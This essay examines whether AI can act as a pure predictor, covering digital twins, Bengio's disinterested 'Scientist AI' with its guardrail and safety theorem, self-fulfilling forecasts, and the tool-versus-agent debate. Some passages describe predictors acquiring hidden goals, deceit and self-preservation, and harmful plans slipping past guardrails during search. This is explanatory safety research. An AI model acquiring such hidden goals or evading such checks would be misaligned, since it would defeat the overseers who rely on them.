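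In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) replies to Lovén by separating three tasks. Evaluation means checking something against a criterion, such as whether a report covers fire safety. Organisational judgment means deciding which considerations matter and what to conclude from them. Authorisation means deciding whether that is enough to commit the organisation. Evaluation may become very cheap, so a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions could check all of them. But the other two tasks won't necessarily become cheaper too, and more evaluation doesn't necessarily provide much more evidence. Hill cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

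### How well do models predict people's judgments?

The most ambitious tests use digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about a particular person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a promising early result in which twins built from a public dataset of people's answers to more than 500 questions predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy. That was about 88% as accurate as predicting people's answers from their own earlier answers to the same questions.

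In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then tested twins from the same dataset on new questions. They ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes registered in advance, such as whether someone would share a particular article. They invited the original participants back and compared each person's answer with the twin's. Accuracy measures how close the two answers are, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

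| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model gained 0.119 over random answers with the full data and 0.105 with none, so nearly nine-tenths of the improvement came from general patterns in how people answer. The correlations show that the full data helped the model tell people apart, but not by much. The twins did better on averages, and Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average of a sample of ten people. That might be enough for rough market research, but it isn't much use to someone who wants a machine to make decisions for her.

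Later studies fit this pattern. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce individuals' personality scores. Many models stayed close to the population average, which keeps the average error low but misses how individuals differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether models can recognise which answer suits a particular user. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that trained reward models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers. The human raters agreed with one another only moderately, which may partly explain the low correlation.

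Models predict the shared opinion of a group of experts better, at least on some tasks. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), three experts from each of four communities compared a model's response with a real one from their community, and the combined verdict of several models matched the expert majority in about 78% of cases. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average scores of 16 experts, while the correlation between pairs of experts was only 0.158. That comparison overstates the model's advantage, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores. If every pair of experts had a correlation of 0.158, one more expert's scores would have a correlation of roughly 0.34 with the average of the 16. The model's correlation is still higher, but nearly all the scores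 were close to the maximum, so small differences could change the ranking a lot.

In other cases, models clearly fail to match people's judgments. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) asked models and experts to compare replies to hateful posts. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When the models compared replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B averaged 0.390 with other models but only 0.107 with the experts. A company that checked this model only against other models would have overestimated its agreement with experts.

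A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how people and five models judged whistleblowers. The models broadly matched people's moral verdicts but attributed kinder and less hostile motives to the whistleblowers than people did. In four of the five models, signs of a competitive motive also affected judgments of character less than they did in people. Such a model could agree with people on every familiar case but disagree on a new one where motive matters more.

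### Predicting a decision and having the right to make it

Predicting people's decisions perfectly wouldn't settle who should make them. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an older algorithm by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that predicts a US Supreme Court justice's vote from the other eight justices' votes and the record of past cases, ignoring what the case is about. It correctly predicts 83% of individual votes. Even 100% accuracy wouldn't entitle the algorithm to vote in a justice's place, because the law gives the vote to a person who holds an office, hears the arguments and can be asked for reasons.

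When patients can no longer decide for themselves, many countries expect a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard, called substituted judgment, into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and an ethical claim that doctors should act on the answer. A machine might help with the first, but the second has to come from ethics and law. The standard also applies only to patients who have lost the capacity to decide. If an adult who can still decide refuses an operation that a program predicted she would accept, the prediction was wrong and her refusal stands.

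People can also have the authority to decide for someone without predicting their wishes well. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that relatives are often wrong about what patients want, and that many find the responsibility very stressful. These are serious reasons to give them a prediction to consult. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to predict a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, religion, education and so on. Newer proposals would train a language model on the patient's own messages and records.

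Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if those records show what the patient wanted, the family can read them, and if they don't, the model will rely on what similar people want. The digital-twin results support her second point. Her first is weaker, because few families could read twenty years of messages in time, and a program that found the relevant ones would be useful. But patients may have changed their minds since writing those messages. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, and it argues that a prediction should inform the decision without settling it alone.

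People's right to decide rests on more than knowing their own wants best, so an AI that predicts those wants accurately does not always have the authority to decide for them. For some choices accurate prediction is nearly enough, and few people mind when a music service picks the next song. But a decision about a kidney or a flammable battery affects other people, who may want someone they can question and hold responsible. People also form their views partly by deciding, so a prediction made beforehand can miss a view they would have reached only by thinking the question through.

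People can still hand authority to a machine deliberately. A bank does so when it lets software refuse payments above a certain fraud risk. Hill notes that a policy can authorise actions in advance, without anyone approving each one. The battery engineer might tell her agent to order any test it predicts she would approve. If it places 400 orders and its predictions are right 95% of the time, about 20 will be for tests she would have refused. She authorised those orders too by approving the rule, although she never judged any of them.

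## Is an AI that only predicts safe, and can it be useful?

The economists who called AI a prediction machine were describing a division of labour between AI and people. Some safety researchers want to enforce such a division by keeping powerful AI as a predictor and leaving the goals and actions to people. A system with no goal of its own can't pursue a bad one and has no reason to resist being switched off.

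The idea goes back to proposals for AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions. In much of the early work, including a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, researchers imagined that a superintelligent system already existed and asked how people could contain it. But a contained system that has goals can still choose its answers to serve them.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed training a system called Scientist AI that never acquires goals. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning. One part of the system would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Today's language models learn to imitate people and may pick up deceit and self-preservation as a result. A Scientist AI would learn to explain such behaviour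 without copying it. Bengio and colleagues wanted it to help human scientists, check the actions of riskier AI agents, and assist research on building more capable AI safely.

### How the 2026 design works

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a formal design for the predictor at the centre of this plan. They call it disinterested because nothing in its training should treat one outcome in the world as better than another.

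The predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language that must be true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." This requirement excludes "Red is the best color" but allows a statement that a particular person prefers red.

Before training, software separates what people say from what is true. If the battery company's laboratory measures a cathode's capacity, the measurement goes in as a fact. If a supplier's website claims that the cathode keeps 90% of its capacity after 2,000 charges, the record says only that the supplier made this claim, with the source and date. Whether the claim is true becomes a separate statement, and the predictor must give it a probability. Suppose that 30% of similar cathodes last that long, and that suppliers advertise it 90% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives

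0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49

so the claim is about as likely to be false as true. A model that had only learned to continue text might simply repeat the supplier's figure.

Training pushes the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which means the probabilities that follow from a starting belief, or prior, once the data are taken into account:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here P_0 is the prior, which favours simpler causal explanations, D_n is a fixed dataset of n records, and y is the statement in question, given the context x. The training objective reaches zero only when the predictor's answer to every question matches the posterior's. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for so many statements, so a real system would approximate it. A second learned program, the Explainer, helps by proposing unobserved statements that may be relevant to the question, such as that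 the cathode's coating reacts with the electrolyte. The predictor estimates how likely these statements are and averages over them. The statements also give people a line of reasoning to check.

The main safety feature is consequence-invariant training. Every update depends only on the fixed dataset and the prior, not on the effects of the predictor's output in the world. The developer must not reward the predictor for good results, penalise it for bad ones, or keep whichever saved version forecast best after release. Chatbot training breaks this rule when it rewards an answer for pleasing the person who rates it. The predictor can still learn to forecast what its own answers would cause. If someone later records those effects, they can enter the dataset for a new training run as ordinary observations.

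Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Roughly, if relabelling future chance events leaves the prior unchanged, training should treat the original and relabelled versions alike. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. Its chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range comes true. A predictor with a hidden preference for 5 could steer the number there by forecasting a rise when it was below 5 and a fall when it was above. A predictor that obeyed the symmetry couldn't do this, because if it pushed the number up at 3, it would have to push it down equally hard at −3, away from 5. But it could still steer towards 0, because pushing down at 3 and equally hard up at −3 satisfies the symmetry. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has.

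Finally, a guardrail program screens each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the log-odds of some harm that people have defined, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. For example, if an answer would raise the chance of a factory fire from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would block the answer.

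### What the safety theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior itself satisfies their invariance condition. Real training would stop short of the posterior, so their main theorem concerns imperfect predictors. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the chosen harm by more than a set amount. At any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

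R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines of arithmetic because the theorem assumes that training can't multiply the dangerous share by more than C. How reassuring the bound is depends on the sizes of C and R, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

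Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually harms the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But errors in a trained model often have a common cause. A predictor that came to treat flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages for that reason. If training often produced this tendency, a pattern of errors that is extremely rare among random predictors would become common among trained ones. C would then be enormous, and the bound would be uninformative. Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant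 training contains no signal favouring such patterns, so they could become common only by accident. That makes a large C less likely, but we still don't know how large C is.

A network might also contain a hidden process that pursues a goal while producing plausible explanations. Bengio and colleagues expect such a process either to appear in the Explainer's statements or to cause coordinated departures from the posterior, which training penalises. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network could have beliefs that never appear in its statements.

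The theorem also measures safety against the posterior, not the truth. If the data give no sign that a new solvent is explosive, a predictor that reports the posterior accurately will miss the danger, and this isn't a failure under the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, hostile inputs, or interactions between several predictors. It separately assumes that the guardrail would be good enough if the predictor were perfect. Small risks from many answers could also add up to a large one.

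The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It specifies what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no algorithm for it. The design also requires training the predictor from scratch rather than starting from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting one as a preliminary test. They also propose searching for dangerous predictors among systems with similar loss. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim.

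### When a forecast makes itself true

Even a system that only answers questions affects the world when people act on its answers. A regulator might ask an AI how likely a bank is to fail, then publish the forecast. If the forecast is low, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it is high, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Either forecast, 5% or 99%, would be correct once published.

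Many developers score forecasts by log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. The expected losses are

- low forecast (5%): −0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.20
- high forecast (99%): −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.06

The high forecast scores better because it makes the outcome nearly certain, and nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict. If a developer trained a system on the results of thousands of such published forecasts, training would favour predicting failure. The system could do this without lying, because each forecast would match the bank's real chance of failing once people had read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers this a plausible way for a predictor to acquire a hidden goal, namely a preference for worlds that are easier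 to predict.

Machine-learning researchers call the general theory performative prediction, a name from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. In this theory, the data depend on the predictions that people release. A prediction is performatively stable if it is still the best one after people have reacted to it. It is performatively optimal if no other prediction, released in its place, would have a lower loss after people had reacted. In the bank example, 5% and 99% are both stable, but only 99% is optimal. A developer who minimises error after release is therefore looking for the 99% prediction, which causes the bank to fail.

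Heitzig traces the puzzle to a debate that began in 1928 about whether anyone can make correct public predictions of social events. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, proved that a correct prediction exists if people's reactions change continuously with the forecast. If reactions change abruptly, there may be no correct prediction. For example, a government might rescue any bank whose published chance of failure is 50% or more. If a rescued bank has a 5% chance of failing and a bank that isn't rescued has an 80% chance, no published forecast can be correct. The closest is just below 50%, which is about 30 percentage points too low.

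In the original example, the developer could remove the incentive by asking how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody read the forecast. During training, the developer could delete a random sample of forecasts before anyone saw them and score the system only on those. A forecast that nobody reads can't start a bank run, so the system would gain nothing by predicting failure. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested a similar safeguard, in which the system makes predictions about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect.

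A forecast made as if nobody will read it may be wrong once people do. Suppose that depositors panic at any published figure above 20%, and that the bank would have a 30% chance of failing if nobody published anything. The system correctly answers 30%. The regulator publishes this, depositors panic, and the chance of failure rises to 99%. The expected log loss of the published figure is about 1.20, far worse than that of either self-fulfilling forecast. If the chance without a forecast had been 10%, publishing it would not have caused a panic. Heitzig objects to the method on these grounds, because anyone who asks the question already knows that she will read the answer. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't fully solve the problem, since the regulator may treat the bank differently after reading it.

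The predictor in the 2026 design instead treats publication as an intervention, an outside action whose effects it must forecast. It separately estimates the chance of failure if the regulator publishes 5%, 99%, or nothing. Each question has a single answer, so the predictor never has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. The surrounding software makes that choice under written rules that people can audit. For example, Bengio and colleagues allow a rule to choose the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which here means publishing 5%.

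Heitzig would remove this choice too, by having the system use a fixed mathematical rule to calculate a range and report that. In the simplest version, one end of the range is the chance without a forecast. The other is the self-fulfilling value reached by starting from that chance and repeatedly updating it for how people would react. For the bank, a forecast of 30% would cause a panic, which raises the chance to 99%, so the range is 30% to 99%. If depositors react to a range as they would to some figure inside it, they will panic at this one as well.

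| How the system chooses | Published forecast | Chance of failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error after publication | 99% | 99% |
| Chance if nobody reads the forecast | 30% | 99% |
| Heitzig's range | 30% to 99% | 99% |
| Written rule that prefers less harm | 5% | 5% |

A broader version of Heitzig's rule includes every self-fulfilling value, but its range of 5% to 99% would give the regulator almost no information. Only one method in the table saves the bank, and it does so because a person has told the software that failure is worse than survival. Economists call this judgment. It is easy in this case, but it would be much harder for a forecast that might change the result of an election.

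Buyers could also bring back the incentive that consequence-invariant training removes. If regulators compare the track records of two forecasting products, they will see a loss of 0.06 for the one that predicts failure and 0.20 for the one that reassures depositors. They may well buy the first, even if both developers followed the rule throughout training.

### Dangerous plans and programs that act

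A system with no goals can still give a dangerous answer. A battery engineer might ask for the plan most likely to produce a cheaper cathode by the end of the year, and the plan might involve stealing a competitor's design or skipping the fire tests. The predictor would not carry out these steps, but someone who trusted it might.

The guardrail should block such a plan if the predictor detects the harm. This protection weakens when software searches through many plans. If the software generates 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail misses 2% of the harmful ones, two harmful plans get through. If harmful shortcuts also make a plan more likely to succeed, a search for the most promising plan may well pick one of those two. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining harm well enough to withstand this kind of search would arguably already solve the alignment problem,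 which is how to get AI to do what people intend.

Someone can also turn a predictor into an agent with a short program. The program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to find the one most likely to achieve the goal, carries out that action, records the result and starts again. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theoretical agent called AIXI that has much the same structure. AIXI's model of the world is a Bayesian predictor, and a planning procedure uses that model to choose actions.

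Mathematically, the two are close relatives. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares two ways of describing an agent. In one, the agent's goal is a utility function u, which scores each possible course of events. In the other, the goal is a probability distribution g over observations, and the agent chooses actions that should make its observations fit g. A formula translates between them:

u = Σ log g(x_t)

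where x_t is what the agent observes at time t. If g gives a passed fire test a probability of 0.9 and a failed one 0.1, a pass scores −0.11 and a failure −2.30, so an agent that acts to fit g will try to pass. An ordinary predictor adjusts its probabilities to fit what it observes. Once a program also chooses actions to fit a target distribution, the system has a goal.

Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't stop anyone from using the predictor in an agent. They would put such an agent's goals in code that people can inspect, and have the predictor check each action for harm. That would be better than an agent whose goals formed by accident during training. But the check protects people only while it stays on, and someone who obtained the predictor could build an agent without it. A goal that people can read may also be a bad one, like the engineer's original instruction,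 which left out fire safety.

### What a predictor could do for science

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that a system doesn't need human-like agency to generate hypotheses or design experiments. A predictor could supply the probabilities, and a simple program could use them to rank experiments by how much researchers would learn from each.

Suppose the new cathode loses capacity too quickly, either because its particles crack or because it reacts with the electrolyte, and the two causes are equally likely. The predictor estimates that an X-ray scan would show cracks with probability 90% if cracking is the cause and 10% if the reaction is. It also estimates that heating the cell would speed up the loss with probability 80% if cracking is the cause and 70% if the reaction is. Learning the cause for certain would provide one bit of information. On average, the scan provides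 0.53 bits and the heating test about 0.01, so the company should run the scan first unless it costs far more. If the scan shows cracks, the probability that cracking is the cause rises from 50% to 90%.

The same predictor could estimate which published results are likely to hold up, or which of sixty samples the laboratory should test next. In mathematics, the Explainer could produce a proof sketch, and the predictor could estimate whether the conjecture follows. None of this requires the system to act on the world.

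Someone still has to make the samples, run the scan and decide how much fire risk is acceptable. People can do this with the predictor's advice, but the work would be slow when each small step depends on the result of the last. If a simulation crashes at night, a predictor can identify the likely cause when the engineer asks, while an agent could repair the simulation and restart it. If a job has 300 such steps and the engineer needs ten minutes to read and act on each answer, the job will take 50 hours of her time.

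Software around the predictor could take over some of this. The 2026 design allows it to search databases or run code, as long as the results only inform the current answer and don't train the predictor to steer events. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent with such tools to later work, but a company that wants to save those 50 hours may start using an agent before that work is done.

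## Why have predictors been turned into agents?

AI companies have spent the past few years turning predictors into agents. Two writers on AI risk argued in 2012 about whether this would happen, long before anyone had a general-purpose predictor or agent.

### Google Maps as the default

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that the organisation neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

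Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always choose to write the tool. Nearly all software could run as a tool, so he thought that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Some people expected rival teams to build agents anyway in a race for power. He replied that teams that reckless wouldn't use anyone's safety theory either, so the remedy was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

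Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), answering for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a tool able to plan anything difficult would need most of the machinery of an agent. No program can score every possible action, so it has to search selectively, and what it finds depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. Anyone can compute exactly what a series of turns will do to a Rubik's Cube, but it took researchers about 30 years to establish that some positions need 20 moves and to write a program that never needs more. A planning tool would also have to work out what its user wants and explain its advice. The only justification available for a move by Deep Blue, the chess computer, was a tree of billions of positions. And if designers reward a tool for explanations that people accept, they give it an incentive to choose explanations for their effect on people.

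Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without user input, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the few programs that request their input and forget the rest. Developers generally leave out human input when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and he expected AI developers to do the same.

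### Acting without waiting, and choosing what to learn from

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the most detailed case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. His two arguments support different conclusions.

The first reason is economic. An agent is worth more than a tool because it acts without waiting for a person. A trading program that paused for approval would miss the price, and in slower work the pauses add up. Agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per OpenAI researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 and the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 46 hours of work, which nobody could approve step by step in one day. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher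 used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it is still a lot to spend just to save people from approving each step.

Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose their own data, experiments and computations. Suppose the battery company wants to find the temperature at which a cathode starts to break down, somewhere within a range of 100 degrees. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs about 2,000 of them to locate that point to within a tenth of a degree. A system that chooses each temperature needs only ten, because it can test the middle of the remaining range and halve it every time. For an acceptable error ε, the number of tests grows roughly as 1/ε when they are random and as log(1/ε) when they are chosen this way. Real problems are rarely this simple, but most of the extra random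 tests are still wasted because they fall where the answer is already clear.

Data from people also has gaps. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of how to recover from one. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, which brought it to professional level. It became better than any human only after it played against itself and reached positions not in the records.

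Gwern extends the argument to choices inside the program, such as which part of the input to attend to, how long to compute, and how to design the network. He acknowledges that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power. A bigger weakness is that he uses "action" both for internal choices, like attending to one word more than another, and for very different acts in the world, like ordering a chemical or deleting a file. The ten temperature tests don't need an agent with broad freedom, because a short program could choose each test and then stop. So the second argument shows that choosing data is valuable, but the pressure to let a system act freely in the world comes mostly from the first.

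### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative in 2019. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a defined job with limited time and resources, delivering the result and then stopping. The battery company might use one service to read papers, another to estimate capacity, a third to design tests and a fourth to look for fire risks. Some of these services would act, so they are more than tools in Karnofsky's sense, but none would need to pursue the cheaper cathode as a long-term aim. Drexler thought services could also automate the development of better services, so people could have very capable AI without building one all-purpose agent.

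Much of the current use of AI resembles managing a lot of contractors. Companies sell access to models by the request, coding agents return their work and stop, and developers often use one model to check another. iXBT reported that by mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

The main difference is that Drexler's services could be specialists, whereas now one general model does most of the jobs under different instructions. A developer can therefore easily remove the boundaries between jobs. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* raises the concern that whatever methods produce trustworthy systems from such parts would let someone else build an agent with bad goals. It also quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".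 Drexler's model depends on people keeping the jobs bounded, and work stops at every boundary until somebody restarts it.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

A language model only produces text, so the program that turns it into an agent, called a scaffold, has to give it tools and run a loop. Suppose the battery simulation crashes at night:

1. The scaffold sends the model a text that contains the engineer's instruction, a description of the available tools and a record of the work so far.
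2. The model continues the text with a command in a set format, such as one to open the error log.
3. The scaffold recognises the command and runs it.
4. It adds the contents of the log to the text and sends the longer text back to the model.

The loop repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or text. Karnofsky's separate "execute" step still exists in the scaffold, and a developer could replace it with a message asking the engineer for permission.

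A loop alone is not enough for long jobs, because errors accumulate. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 300 steps right and one mistake ruins the job, it succeeds 0.99^300 ≈ 5% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it succeeds 0.999^300 ≈ 74% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, attributes models' growing ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

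Developers improve this ability by training models on whole jobs. In one common method, the model tries the same task several times and a program scores each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely (with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75) and the steps in the failing ones less likely (with a weight of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25). If a passing attempt included rereading the log and trying a second repair, the model becomes more likely to do so again, though nobody showed it how. The method works best where a program can check success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits it with the gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing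 a research direction.

### How much work one instruction can start

METR measures the length of job that an agent can handle with a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to the agent's results. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

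where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a 12-hour horizon and an illustrative b of 0.8, an agent would complete about 81% of two-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and a quarter of 48-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not running time, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

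METR's 2025 paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that prediction was much too low.

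These numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long and had to guess how long some of them would take a person. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

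Equal multiples of the time horizon may not mean equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR published its next measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The measurement included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found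 none of the designs useful.

Agents do less well on real work than on METR's tests. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Taken at face value, the 46% suggests that their 50% horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, is perhaps two or three hours, well below the 12 hours METR found for a model from February. Success also varies widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that serves models to users.

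Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) concludes from company data of this kind that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He has a good case about current ability, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR itself says that results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The rate of improvement is harder to judge from company data, because staff may give agents harder jobs as the models get better. Even on the lower figures, one sentence from an engineer can start several hours' worth of skilled work, with roughly even odds of success.

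### Is it still a prediction machine?

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that predicting the next word is not a real goal, because it isn't about the world and the model's predictions don't affect which words come next. He also thought that such models learn what people would say rather than what would happen, and that they don't learn from the consequences of their actions once they are in use.

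In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" (a token is a word or part of one) confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, and many neuroscientists think the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next. But someone doing a sum isn't thinking about sex or her next sensation. Likewise, a model trained to predict tokens can do arithmetic by ordinary arithmetical steps.

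In his best example, the task really is to predict a token. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude decides where to break a line of text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. A separate internal feature for every possible count would be wasteful, and a single feature that grew with the count would be too imprecise. Instead, the model represents the count as a position on a helix in six dimensions, and compares it with the line width by rotating one curve against another. Prediction produced this mechanism, but calling the model a predictor would not help anyone guess that it was there.

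Sutton and Alexander disagree less than they seem to. Alexander says that the model probably isn't thinking about words at all, and he doesn't claim that its goal is to predict them. This is consistent with Sutton's view that prediction supplies no goal. Much of their remaining disagreement depends on whether "goal" means the training objective or whatever best explains the behaviour, and Sutton himself used the second meaning in 2016. They also have a factual disagreement about how much a model can learn about the world from text. The Othello experiment supports Alexander, but only for a case where the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas no amount of writing about batteries determines how an untested cathode will age.

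An agent makes predictions as it works, but calling it a "prediction machine" leaves out the part that chooses what to do. Before reward training, a model that gives a word a 70% probability is estimating what comes next in a text, and people can check that estimate against real texts. After training that rewards finished jobs, a 70% probability of opening the error log means that the model tends to open the log in such situations. There is no fact to check this probability against, so it can be judged only by how well the tendency helps get jobs done.

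### Does finishing long jobs mean wanting something?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argued in 2023 that succeeding at long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same. Long tasks involve unforeseen obstacles. A system that switched to a new goal at each obstacle would rarely finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same goal. Soares used "want" only to describe behaviour. In this sense, a chess program that wins whatever its opponent does "wants" checkmate, whether or not it feels anything.

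Soares admitted that this was close to a tautology. His second claim is more worrying, though he said he had less argument for it. He claimed that the target an AI keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on or its users asked for. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they want good food, warmth and friends, and they invented contraception. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and that companies want this because their customers do.

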